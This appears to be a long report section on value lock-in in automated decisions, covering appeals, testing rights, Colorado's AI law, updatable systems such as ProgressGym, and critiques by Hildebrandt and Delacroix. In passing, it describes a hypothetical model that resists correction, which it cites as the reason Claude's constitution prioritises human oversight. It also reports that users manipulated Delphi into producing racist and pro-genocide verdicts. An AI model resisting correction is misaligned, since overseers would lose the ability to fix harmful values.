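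Freiesleben and colleagues look instead for evidence that should make a lender reverse its decision. One source is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. The models are equally accurate overall, but 60 refuse this applicant and 40 approve her. Whichever decision she deserves, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong, which gives the lender little reason to insist on its answer. Disagreement is much less useful for challenging old values, because all 100 models learned from the same files. If those files contain an outdated assumption, the models will probably agree on it.

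An applicant can also show that the lender had a fact wrong and that the correct fact would have changed the result, or she can present information the system did not use. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he has good grounds for thinking the model is wrong about him, even if it is accurate for most patients.

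### Testing a system with altered inputs

Collier exposed the program at St George's by entering the same applicant twice with different details. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving everyone who receives an adverse decision the right to run a similar test. They could request access within 30 days to a test version of the system, running the same model that made the decision. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their file and see the scores, but not the code. In Stewart's hypothetical example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring screen that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

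A change that turns a rejection into an acceptance would give her grounds for appeal. So would a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a smaller shift close to the threshold, or at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. She would not win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference. This duty to justify is the most useful part of the proposal for challenging outdated values. A lender, for example, could tell a divorced applicant that divorced borrowers default three times as often as married ones. The dispute would then rightly be about whether that is an acceptable reason to charge her more.

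Fifty queries can run out quickly. Huang and Grote note that a rejected candidate might have got an interview as a white man, yet changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference. A thorough tester therefore has to try combinations. With n yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 altered files, which is 31 for five characteristics and 63 for six. Unlimited queries would let people reconstruct the model or extract private information from it, so Huang and Grote accept a limit and suggest case workers who know which queries are worth making. Behm, for example, knew about his illness but might not have guessed that it affected his test results. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart's answer is unannounced testing by regulators.

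Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among resolved cases, claimants who obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Access to evidence may not be what won these cases, as Stewart acknowledges, because lawyers turn down claims they cannot prove and strong claims may be the ones that gain access. Another limitation is that one person did all the coding. Six of the defeats are more relevant to outdated values, because evidence is of little use in court until the law recognises the wrong. In these cases, by Stewart's account, claimants against online platforms had full access to the evidence but lost because a US statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what users post.

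### Appeals as evidence about the rule

Several hundred appeals, sorted by reason, are evidence about the rule behind the decisions as well as about the individual cases. Suppose a lender's rule counts divorce against applicants. The lender refuses 10,000 people in a year, 400 of them appeal, and its reviewers reverse 200 of the refusals.

| Reason given | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
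| The lender had a fact wrong | 240 | 180 | 75% |
| The lender ignored relevant evidence | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| The lender should not count divorce | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| All appeals | 400 | 200 | 50% |

Reviewers reversed 50 percent of the 400 refusals that were appealed, but that rate cannot be applied to all 10,000 refusals, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to appeal. If the reviewers were right, at least 200 refusals, or 2 percent of the total, were wrong. The error rate could be as high as 98 percent if all 9,600 people who did not appeal also had good cases.

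A random sample of the unappealed refusals narrows this range. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of them as carefully as they examine appeals and find 24 wrong, or 8 percent. That implies about 768 wrong refusals among the 9,600. Adding the 200 reversals gives 968, an error rate of 9.7 percent, or roughly 6.7 to 12.6 percent allowing for sampling error. Appeals would then have caught only about one wrong refusal in five. The sample can also show which applicants tend not to appeal wrong refusals. If most of the 24 speak little English, for example, the lender should look at its appeals form as well as its rule.

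The lender then needs a threshold for reopening the rule. The threshold should allow for chance, since three reversals out of four appeals are weak evidence of a problem. If reviewers normally reverse a share p of appeals of a certain type, the lender could reopen the rule when the reversal rate among n new appeals exceeds p + 2√(p(1 − p)/n). For a normal rate of 20 percent, the threshold is 28 percent with 100 appeals and 36 percent with 25.

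Reversal rates are good at detecting misapplied rules but not outdated ones. Reviewers who apply the lender's existing policy will reject all 60 objections to counting divorce, so the category that matters most for value lock-in will seem to need the least correction. The random sample has the same weakness, because the same reviewers apply the same policy to it. The lender therefore needs another trigger for review, based on how many people raise the same objection, whether or not they win. Sixty objections are a good reason to check whether public values have changed, though they do not prove it. Abiri proposes similar measures: a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes; periodic reviews of recurring issues; and petitions to amend a rule.

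### The Home Office's visa-sorting tool

A legal challenge ended the use of a "streaming" tool at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The tool rated visa applications red, amber or green by risk, partly on the basis of nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that litigates over technology, sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

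The claimants argued that past refusals fed later risk ratings. Suppose 10 percent of applicants from each of two countries should be refused. Officials are already suspicious of the first country, so they check its applicants closely and find everyone who should be refused. They check the second country's applicants quickly and find only half. The recorded refusal rates will be 10 and 5 percent, which makes the first country look riskier. When those rates feed into later risk ratings, they can seem to justify the closer checks that produced the difference.

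The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, and Stewart credits the judicial review for this. Because the claimants challenged the tool itself, one case ended its use for everyone. An applicant with only her own refusal letter would have struggled to show a pattern across decisions. But the Home Office withdrew the tool before a court ruled, so no judge decided whether the claimants were right about past refusals, and the case set no precedent for people challenging similar systems.

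### Human review under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest some automated decisions, to put their side of the case and to have a human intervene. It applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could avoid it by having a clerk formally approve whatever a credit agency's score implied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by ruling that credit scoring can itself count as an automated decision.

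Stewart observes that the ruling did not address whether people may test the system. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give them that right. They read the right to express one's point of view as a right to submit new evidence, and the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision, including trial runs with different inputs. This reading is reasonable, but courts would have to adopt it. Even then, Article 22 concerns individual decisions. A human reviewer may apply the same outdated policy, and a bank that reverses one refusal has no duty under the article to change its rule.

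### Colorado's change of course

Colorado has moved from relying mainly on institutions to examine themselves towards relying on the people they turn down to challenge decisions. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required organisations using high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments, run risk management programmes and give consumers ways to challenge decisions. Businesses objected to the burden, and the AI company xAI sued. According to the National Law Review (2026), a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped the impact assessments but kept notice, explanation, correction and human review. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in late November that the new law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

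The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an organisation to tell people when it uses an automated system in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. If the result is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and to have someone with the training and authority to override the result review it. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

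These rights are more useful for challenging a lender's misapplication of its rule than for challenging the rule itself. The act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so a widow can make a lender correct its record of her marital status, but a divorced woman cannot make it correct a score that penalises divorce. She can ask a reviewer to override the result, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She also cannot sue under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give an offender 60 days to fix the violation.

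The detailed rules could make outdated assumptions easier to see. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires an organisation that relies on an inference to identify it and the data behind it. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that the employer inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and where she lived. She could then object to the assumption, which she could not do if she knew only her score. The draft also treats an organisation as non-compliant if it cannot explain how its system influenced the decision, which is a demanding test for anyone using a language model.

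Neither side was satisfied with the revised draft that followed in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

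Developers and users of these systems may still carry out some of the discarded assessments voluntarily. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that the new law stops them from shifting liability for discrimination to each other by contract, which gives both a reason to test their systems. But that incentive is limited to what existing discrimination law covers, and an outdated value that the law still permits creates no liability.

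### The people who never appeal

The usual objection to contestation is that few people use it. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people with active credit, and that Europeans make only 2 to 5 requests per 1,000 people for the data that organisations hold on them. Stewart uses these figures to argue that a right to test systems would be affordable, but they may also mean that most people with a grievance never come forward. Rejected applicants at St George's did not know there was anything to challenge, and most test complaints to New York's information line never reached the department responsible. People whom a rule wrongly favours have no reason to complain, so appeals reveal undeserved penalties far more often than undeserved advantages.

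A more serious objection is that individual remedies can leave the rule in place, because losing appeals often costs less than changing the rule. Suppose a lender earns $3 million a year by charging 10,000 divorced borrowers an extra $300 each. If 400 appeal and 200 get their money back, the lender pays $60,000 in refunds. Handling the appeals adds $4,000 at $10 per dispute, the top of the range Stewart gives for credit-report disputes. The lender keeps about 98 percent of the revenue and can advertise a generous appeals process. Abiri warns that if appeals never change policy, the public learns to see the process as a performance.

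Low take-up matters less if a single challenge can change the rule for everyone, as it did in *Reed v. Reed* and with the visa tool. Challengers also need not be ordinary applicants acting alone. Stewart notes that in American housing, trained testers working for civil rights organisations look for discrimination so that home-seekers do not have to. Stewart suggests publicly funded services to do the same for automated systems.

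Software also makes it easier to correct a rule for everyone it affected. In 1980, a bank that revised a loan officer's policy would have had to search thousands of paper files to find those people, but a lender today can remove a penalty for divorced applicants and rerun a year of applications overnight. A law could require this whenever a reviewer upholds an objection to the rule itself. Colorado's law does not, so a lender there could reverse 200 decisions made under the same rule and keep applying it to new applicants.

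## The case for systems that are updated as values change

An audit or a legal challenge can establish that a rule should change, but the institution must also be able to change it. A lender that decides to stop penalising divorce may find that the penalty is spread across thousands of weights, that nobody kept the original files, and that the engineers who understood the program have left. Supporters of updatable systems want designers to address these problems before launch, because values will probably change while the system is in use.

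Suppose a rule rests on five moral assumptions, and each has a 3 percent chance of going out of date in any given year. The chance that all five survive ten years is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22 percent. The designers should therefore expect at least one to fail, even though they can't predict which. On this view, the ability to adapt to changes in values is a design requirement, like accuracy or security. That ability would also make audits more useful. The best interval between reviews rises with the square root of a review's cost, so a design that cut the cost to a quarter would justify reviewing twice as often.

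### What can change

Engineers already have methods for building values into technology, but these methods tend to fix the list of values early in the design. In *Design for value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2018) observed that researchers had paid little attention to how values may change once people are using a system. He proposed a taxonomy of such changes and some technical features for coping with them. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), a commentary he co-wrote, describes five types of value change. Its examples come from other technologies, but each type has a counterpart in automated decisions.

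| Type of change | Example in other technologies | Possible example in a decision system |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | Applicants come to expect reasons they can understand |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Noise from wind turbines made health a concern in their design | Applicants who stammer score badly in automated video interviews, which makes disability a concern |
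| Priorities shift | Car designers began to pay more attention to pedestrians' safety | Courts give more weight to a defendant's liberty and less to the risk of a missed hearing |
| A value's meaning changes | People came to think of privacy mainly in terms of data, and less in terms of space | Employers stop equating fairness with ignoring sex and start comparing selection rates |
| A value's specification changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens | Illinois barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups |

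How much of a system needs updating depends on how values have changed. A shift in priorities may require only a new threshold. A change in meaning can require a new target, and a new value may require data that nobody has collected.

### Adaptability, flexibility and robustness

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three design features, one of which is adaptability, meaning that people can change the system's parts or settings. For example, a lender's system is adaptable if staff can remove marital status from its decision rule without rebuilding the rest.

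Flexibility in use means that people can use the same product for different purposes without altering it. A court might use a forecast that a defendant will miss a hearing as a reason to detain him. If opinion turned against that practice, the court could use the same forecast to decide who gets a reminder and a lift to the courthouse.

Value robustness means that a design remains good enough if people come to rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two rules for ranking patients. Its current aim is to save as many years of life as possible, and by that standard rule A scores 95 out of 100 and rule B scores 80. If the aim were to treat the sickest first, A would score 40 and B would score 75. Van der Weij and colleagues would choose the design with the best average across the sets of values, which here is B, at 77.5 to A's 67.5.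 The drawback is that by choosing B, the hospital gives today's patients a worse result by today's standard to prepare for a change in values that may never happen. The average also depends on which sets of values the hospital thought to include.

### Ways of updating a system

The simplest way to update a system is to retrain it on recent cases and discard the old ones. This works only if the labels in the recent cases reflect the new values. Loan officers' judgments will reflect a change in attitudes toward divorce, unless the officers have merely been following the system's recommendations. Repayment records will not reflect that change, so a lender that trains its model on them could retrain it every night and still charge divorced borrowers more.

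A less drastic option is to keep the old cases but give them less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that learn from human preferences, where each training example is a pair of answers and a record of which one somebody preferred. It multiplies the weight of an example from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a lender has 1,000 officers' judgments from each of the last ten years, and the officers changed their view of divorce two years ago. Without weighting, the new view accounts for 20 percent of the data. If γ is 0.9 per year, its share rises to only 29 percent. If γ is 0.5, its share is 75 percent, but the weighted data then give about as much precision as 3,000 equally weighted cases instead of 10,000.

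In tests where preferences drifted, Son and colleagues' method clearly beat standard methods that ignore dates, and it did no worse where preferences stayed the same. They simulated the drift, for example by labelling older examples with one automated judge and newer ones with another. This fairly tests whether the method can follow a change, but real opinion is messier, and somebody still has to choose γ without knowing how fast values are moving.

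Designers can also keep value choices in a separate layer that staff can edit. The lender's model would forecast repayment, and a short, readable file would specify what to do with the forecast. If the lender wants to stop charging people more for having divorced, it can add a line that averages the forecast over marital status. With forecasts of 95 percent for the 60 percent of applicants who are married and 85 percent for the 40 percent who are divorced, everyone's forecast becomes 91 percent, which is above the 90 percent threshold, so nobody pays the higher rate. This change takes an afternoon, leaves a record of who made it, and is easy to undo. The layer works well for changing thresholds, the weights given to different errors, and forbidden inputs. It does much less to correct a bad target or prejudiced labels, because those values are already inside the forecast. Other facts about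 an applicant, such as having a single income, may also still stand in for divorce.

### Rewriting a language model's principles

Some developers train language models partly on written principles, which they can revise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first set of principles in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company replaced it because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations. The replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), came out on 21 January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so the developer does not depend on human feedback alone. Because the principles are applied during training, rewriting them does not change a model already in use. The developer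 has to train again, and Anthropic concedes that even then Claude's behavior may not match the text.

Askell and colleagues expect to revise the document, which they call "a perpetual work in progress", and think that parts of it will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". They mostly explain their reasons and try to cultivate judgment instead of setting strict rules, because they think judgment can adapt to situations that rules don't cover. This could reduce the need for rewriting, since a model that understands why discrimination is wrong might recognise a new form of it. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. This is a disadvantage for a lender, because a disposition to view divorced applicants a little less favourably is harder for an auditor to find than a line in a file that adds a surcharge for divorce.

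The document also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other priorities, including ethics, during the current period of AI development. It explains that training is imperfect, so a model could turn out to have harmful values that people need to find and correct. In van de Poel's terms, this protects adaptability, because a model that resisted correction could not be updated.

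### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the first experimental framework for testing whether a system can keep up with changing values. It uses historical text because researchers can't wait a century for results. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal texts and speeches dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, they took two versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and trained them further on that century's text. The 18 resulting models stand in for the people of each period. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews, and condensed the answers into 19 numbers.

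These stand-ins are rather weak. They began as modern models, and another modern model cleaned the historical texts and translated older English into modern English. When the researchers asked a 13th-century model about God and the King, it generated "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern textbook than someone from that century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More than 99 percent of the documents are in English, so the history they cover is largely that of the English-speaking world.

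The framework sets three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time. In the Follow task, the stand-in for the current century picks the answer it prefers from each pair, an algorithm trains an AI model on these choices, and the researchers compare the model's values with the stand-in's. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of 19 numbers representing those values are in the same proportions. A perfect match throughout would score 8 in total. The Predict task uses the same information but gives more credit for resembling later centuries, and its maximum score is 45.

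In Coevolve, the AI model and the simulated human influence each other. The researchers train the simulated human first on answers from the next century's stand-in, to represent the ordinary course of history, and then on the AI model's answers, to represent its influence on users. They score how closely the simulated human comes to resemble the people of later centuries, again out of 45. An AI model that held its users back would score badly.

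Qiu and colleagues tried two families of algorithm. "Lifelong" algorithms retrain the AI model on each century's preferences, starting from either the previous century's version or the original. "Extrapolative" algorithms forecast future preferences and train on the forecast. A preference for answer A is scored as +1 and a preference for answer B as −1. If people preferred B last century and prefer A now, a straight line through the two points gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3 for the next century. The algorithm puts three copies of the preference for A into the training data.

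The second-order version fits a curve to three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. By the formula in the researchers' proof, the forecast is 6 times the current preference, minus 8 times the previous one, plus 3 times the one before that. Suppose people accepted a practice two centuries ago, had rejected it by the next century, and still reject it today. The preferences are −1, +1 and +1, and the forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5. The curve treats a settled moral change as a trend that has peaked, and predicts that people will strongly favour the old practice again. (The researchers' shorter definition of the method implies a curve of one degree lower, which would forecast no reversal.)

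The researchers combined each algorithm with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, then trains the main model to produce outputs that the separate model predicts people will prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model. The table gives the better result where the researchers tried both starting points.

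| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF (of 8) | Follow, DPO (of 8) | Predict, RLHF (of 45) | Predict, DPO (of 45) | Coevolve, RLHF (of 45) | Coevolve, DPO (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | Failed | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | Failed | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not clearly help. A lifelong algorithm that made no forecasts scored highest on Predict, the task designed to reward foresight. Second-order extrapolation scored highest on Coevolve, but by only 0.31 points out of 45. Extrapolation did better with RLHF on the first two tasks, which the researchers attributed to its stability. On Coevolve with RLHF, it damaged the AI model's ability to follow instructions so badly that the researchers could not score the model.

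Repeated updating also carried a risk. With first-order extrapolation and RLHF, the score on Follow was 6.24 when each update started from the original model and 0.58 when each built on the last. An institution that updates often should probably keep a clean copy of its original model.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and used only the smaller models. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the models representing different centuries gave similar answers on some groups of questions, and the benchmark results include no score for a model that never updates. ProgressGym is more valuable for turning a vague worry into tasks other researchers can attempt than for its findings about which algorithm works.

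### Noise and speed

Many researchers have since adopted the idea that a system's values need continual adjustment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, concludes that the work has to continue throughout a system's life. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym in a growing body of such research, alongside a proposal to judge a system by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole period instead of at each decision.

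Individuals often contradict themselves, a difficulty that ProgressGym leaves out. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Over three to five sessions within about two weeks, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Models trained to predict the answers of the least consistent participants had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models for the most consistent.

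Some of these changes may be moral learning. Some participants came to rely more on the factor they thought most important, perhaps because they had worked out what they believed, or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't distinguish the two. If people have changed their minds, it makes sense to give their recent answers more weight, but if the changes are noise from fatigue, erratic answers should be discounted. A lender that updates its rule from last month's judgments could easily mistake one loan officer's tiredness for a broad change in values. Two weeks is a short time for values to change, though, and the participants were not doctors, so the study is better evidence about noise than about moral change.

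Updating too slowly also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Circumstances change steadily, and people gradually adopt values that suit them. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, based on the past, and pulls the user towards it. In the long run, people's values lag behind their circumstances by (1 + α/λ)/w time steps, where w is how fast people learn from their circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast it updates its estimate.

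If w is 0.05, people without an assistant lag by 20 steps. With α and λ both at 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps, and raising λ to 0.4 as well brings it back to 40. A strong influence therefore does much less harm if the assistant updates quickly. Tomašev and colleagues add that if institutions follow public opinion, the assistants slow institutional change too. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement of real people, and a credit score influences people less than an assistant they use every day. But the result suggests that outdated systems could delay the changes in opinion that would reveal they are outdated.

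### When opinion moves the wrong way

Suppose that after a terrorist attack the public turns against recent immigrants, and loan officers begin to refuse them. A system that retrains on recent judgments will learn to refuse them too, and the faster it updates, the sooner it will do so. The immigrants would be better off under the old rule. Updating would not have helped at St George's either, because the new labels would have come from the same selection panel.

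Following current opinion is different from following better-justified values, and the formal work mostly measures how well systems follow current opinion. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a beneficial change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people. They propose weakening an assistant's pull on its user whenever the user's values fall far behind circumstances. But their formula requires the distance between the user's values and the ones that suit the circumstances. In practice nobody can measure that distance directly, so designers would need a substitute, and choosing one would again raise the question of which values are better justified.

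Extrapolation also assumes that a trend should continue. If support for detaining defendants before trial rises from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over two decades, a straight line predicts 70 percent in the next decade. That forecasts opinion but gives no reason to detain anyone. ProgressGym's scoring has a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, but Predict and Coevolve reward resemblance to later centuries, and would have rewarded cruelty if those centuries had been crueller.

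One reply from defenders of updating is that refusing to update is not neutral, because an unrevised rule also follows the public opinion of the year its data came from. This is true, but it shows only that both policies need a justification.

Systems could also learn from people's reasons, not only their choices. Keswani and colleagues want to ask people why they changed their minds, which would help distinguish changes caused by reflection from those caused by fatigue. Qiu and colleagues suggest using AI to assist with moral philosophy. They concede that extrapolation struggles with wholly new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much of past moral progress. Reasons would be better evidence than a trend, but people can sincerely give bad reasons, so somebody has to judge them.

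The most convincing reply is that making a system able to change is separate from deciding to change it. Van der Weij and colleagues distinguish the values people happen to hold from those that moral reasons support, and say that design should serve the values supported by moral reasons. They recommend monitoring how values change and redesigning the technology where necessary, but this doesn't require software to copy every shift in opinion. A lender could keep its value choices in an editable file, treat a shift in its officers' judgments as a reason to hold a review, and change the file only after people had debated the change. This gives up some of the speed that made automatic updating attractive. It also makes the approach easier to combine with audits and appeals, since both could supply arguments for the debate.

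Defenders can also limit what an update may do. Anthropic's document emphasizes revision and judgment, but it also includes a few hard constraints that Claude should keep even if it becomes convinced that ethics requires breaking them. A lender might similarly forbid any update that makes nationality count against an applicant. That rule would have protected the immigrants in the example, but only because the lender deliberately locked in one of its present values.

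## The case for leaving unsettled moral questions to people

A lender that forbids its system to count nationality against applicants has fixed one moral answer in software because it is confident the answer is right. Nobody has that confidence about many other questions. People disagree about whether divorce may affect the price of a loan, how much risk of a missed hearing justifies detaining a defendant, and whether a hospital should treat the sickest first or save the most years of life. Some scholars think software should not settle such questions at all, even if it is easy to update. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a far larger version of this issue, whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

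### Rules written as code

Written law can last a long time partly because it is vague. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, points to terms such as "reasonableness" and "good faith", whose meaning a court can reconsider when circumstances change. Someone must interpret the words, someone else can contest that interpretation, and an independent court settles the dispute. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Supreme Court read the 1868 constitutional guarantee of "equal protection" as forbidding a preference for men, although earlier judges had not read the same words that way.

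A programmer cannot leave a term open in this way, because someone has to turn a rule into exact conditions before a computer can apply it. Suppose a law lets lenders charge more for "relevant" personal circumstances, and in 1980 a bank's programmers translate that into a list: divorce, unemployment, a recent move. If a court later decided that divorce is not relevant, the law would not need to change, but the program would keep adding the surcharge until somebody rewrote the list. Hildebrandt objects that code folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke", so whoever writes it decides what the norm will mean in every future case, which she calls freezing the future.

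Programmers can add exceptions, but only for circumstances they foresee. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant give more than a million combinations, and the fact that matters may be one that nobody thought to include. An official with some discretion could take it into account. COHUBICOL's *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019), a set of slides from Hildebrandt's research project, describes discretion as recognizing that human judgment adapts, and warns that automation moves this discretion to the system's developer.

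The contrast between text and code is a little too sharp. The Idaho statute that Sally Reed challenged was written law but as rigid as any program. She won because a vaguer text took precedence over the statute and a court was willing to apply that text. Coded rules can be subject to the same check, and Hildebrandt accepts that people can challenge their results in court as long as the systems operate under the rule of law. She worries that a flood of challenges would tempt legislatures to restrict such challenges.

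Hildebrandt's *Code-Driven Law* mostly sets aside predictions learned from data, but it observes that nobody can train an algorithm on future data. Developers have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones, but people change their behaviour in response to predictions, which can undermine that assumption. A learned forecast can therefore fail even if nobody has fixed the meaning of a legal term.

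Many institutions combine learned models with coded rules. In a benefit-fraud system, a model learned from old cases may estimate the probability of fraud, while a coded threshold determines when payments stop. Frequent retraining would update the estimate but not the threshold, which someone chose in advance. For the learned part, *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), also by Hildebrandt, proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require developers, lawyers and the people subject to the decisions to argue over how the system works.

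Language models complicate this distinction, since an institution can give a model a vague written policy without translating it into conditions. A lender could tell the model to charge more only for "relevant" circumstances. That avoids much of the freezing that Hildebrandt attributes to code. But the model's standard of relevance comes from its training, so her point about past data applies instead.

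### Habit and surprise

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, thinks surprise plays a large part in how people change their moral views. She distinguishes two kinds. An ordinary surprise is any event that someone failed to predict. A deeper one makes people reconsider how they understand the world or themselves. A loan officer who sees a divorced man repay early has had an ordinary surprise. If she then gets divorced and has to pay the higher rate charged to divorced borrowers, she may have the deeper kind.

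In Delacroix's account, habits often prevent surprise, but deep surprise also depends on them, because a person without settled expectations has none to overturn. A way of thinking becomes a habit once repetition pushes it out of awareness, so that noticing it again takes effort. Habits also involve bodily feeling, which is why breaking one can be painful or disorienting, as it is for people who quit smoking.

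Software can also become too fixed to respond to change. Suppose a program estimates repayment by averaging all its past cases. Its records cover 10,000 divorced borrowers, 85 percent of whom repaid. If 100 more are added and 70 of them repay, its estimate falls only from 85 percent to 84.85 percent. Researchers can correct this by keeping the program's uncertainty above a minimum, so that new cases continue to count. Delacroix thinks "artificial curiosity" is a better name for this than surprise. The program adjusts a number, without the struggle a person has in giving up a habit.

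Delacroix concludes that autonomous systems that revised their own morals would do so by a different process from ours, and would probably end up with views that people could not understand. This is speculative and has little bearing on a credit score. Her other conclusion matters more for lenders and courts. People who leave moral questions to machines may get out of practice at asking them, until their "moral muscles" are too weak to challenge a bad practice. An outdated rule could then survive for years, even if it could be changed in an afternoon, because no staff member would think to question it. She presents this as a danger and does not try to measure it.

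She also doubts that systems can keep up with moral change by inferring people's values from their behaviour. Few people defy an unjust practice at first, so a system that learns from what most people do is unlikely to treat their defiance as significant and will tend to reinforce the practice.

Delacroix wants professionals to keep their support tools, but she wants the tools to unsettle them regularly. A tool would ask for users' input at intervals and make them check what it had learned. It would sometimes show them an emotionally charged scenario, perhaps in a short video or virtual reality, that presented a case from someone else's side. It might prompt a doctor to think about a patient's vulnerable relative who had not come for help. A lender could show its officers an interview with a divorced borrower about how the higher rate had affected her. The idea is sensible, but Delacroix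 reports no trial of it in a working bank or court, and officers might get used to the interviews as well.

### Delphi and average opinion

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that gave a moral verdict on any situation a visitor typed in. Its developers had trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white online workers in the United States. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi matched the workers' judgments on 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

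Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children as wasteful but $15 million as okay, and that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide judgments. Its website added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy would not solve the problem. They compare Delphi with a contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but anyone can check an ox's weight, whereas average moral opinion shows only what a particular group of people thought at a particular time. In parts of Europe, for example, a majority holds anti-Roma views, and a model trained on opinions there could learn to approve of discrimination. The argument holds even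 if moral questions have true answers, because averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and the prejudices of a period mostly point the same way.

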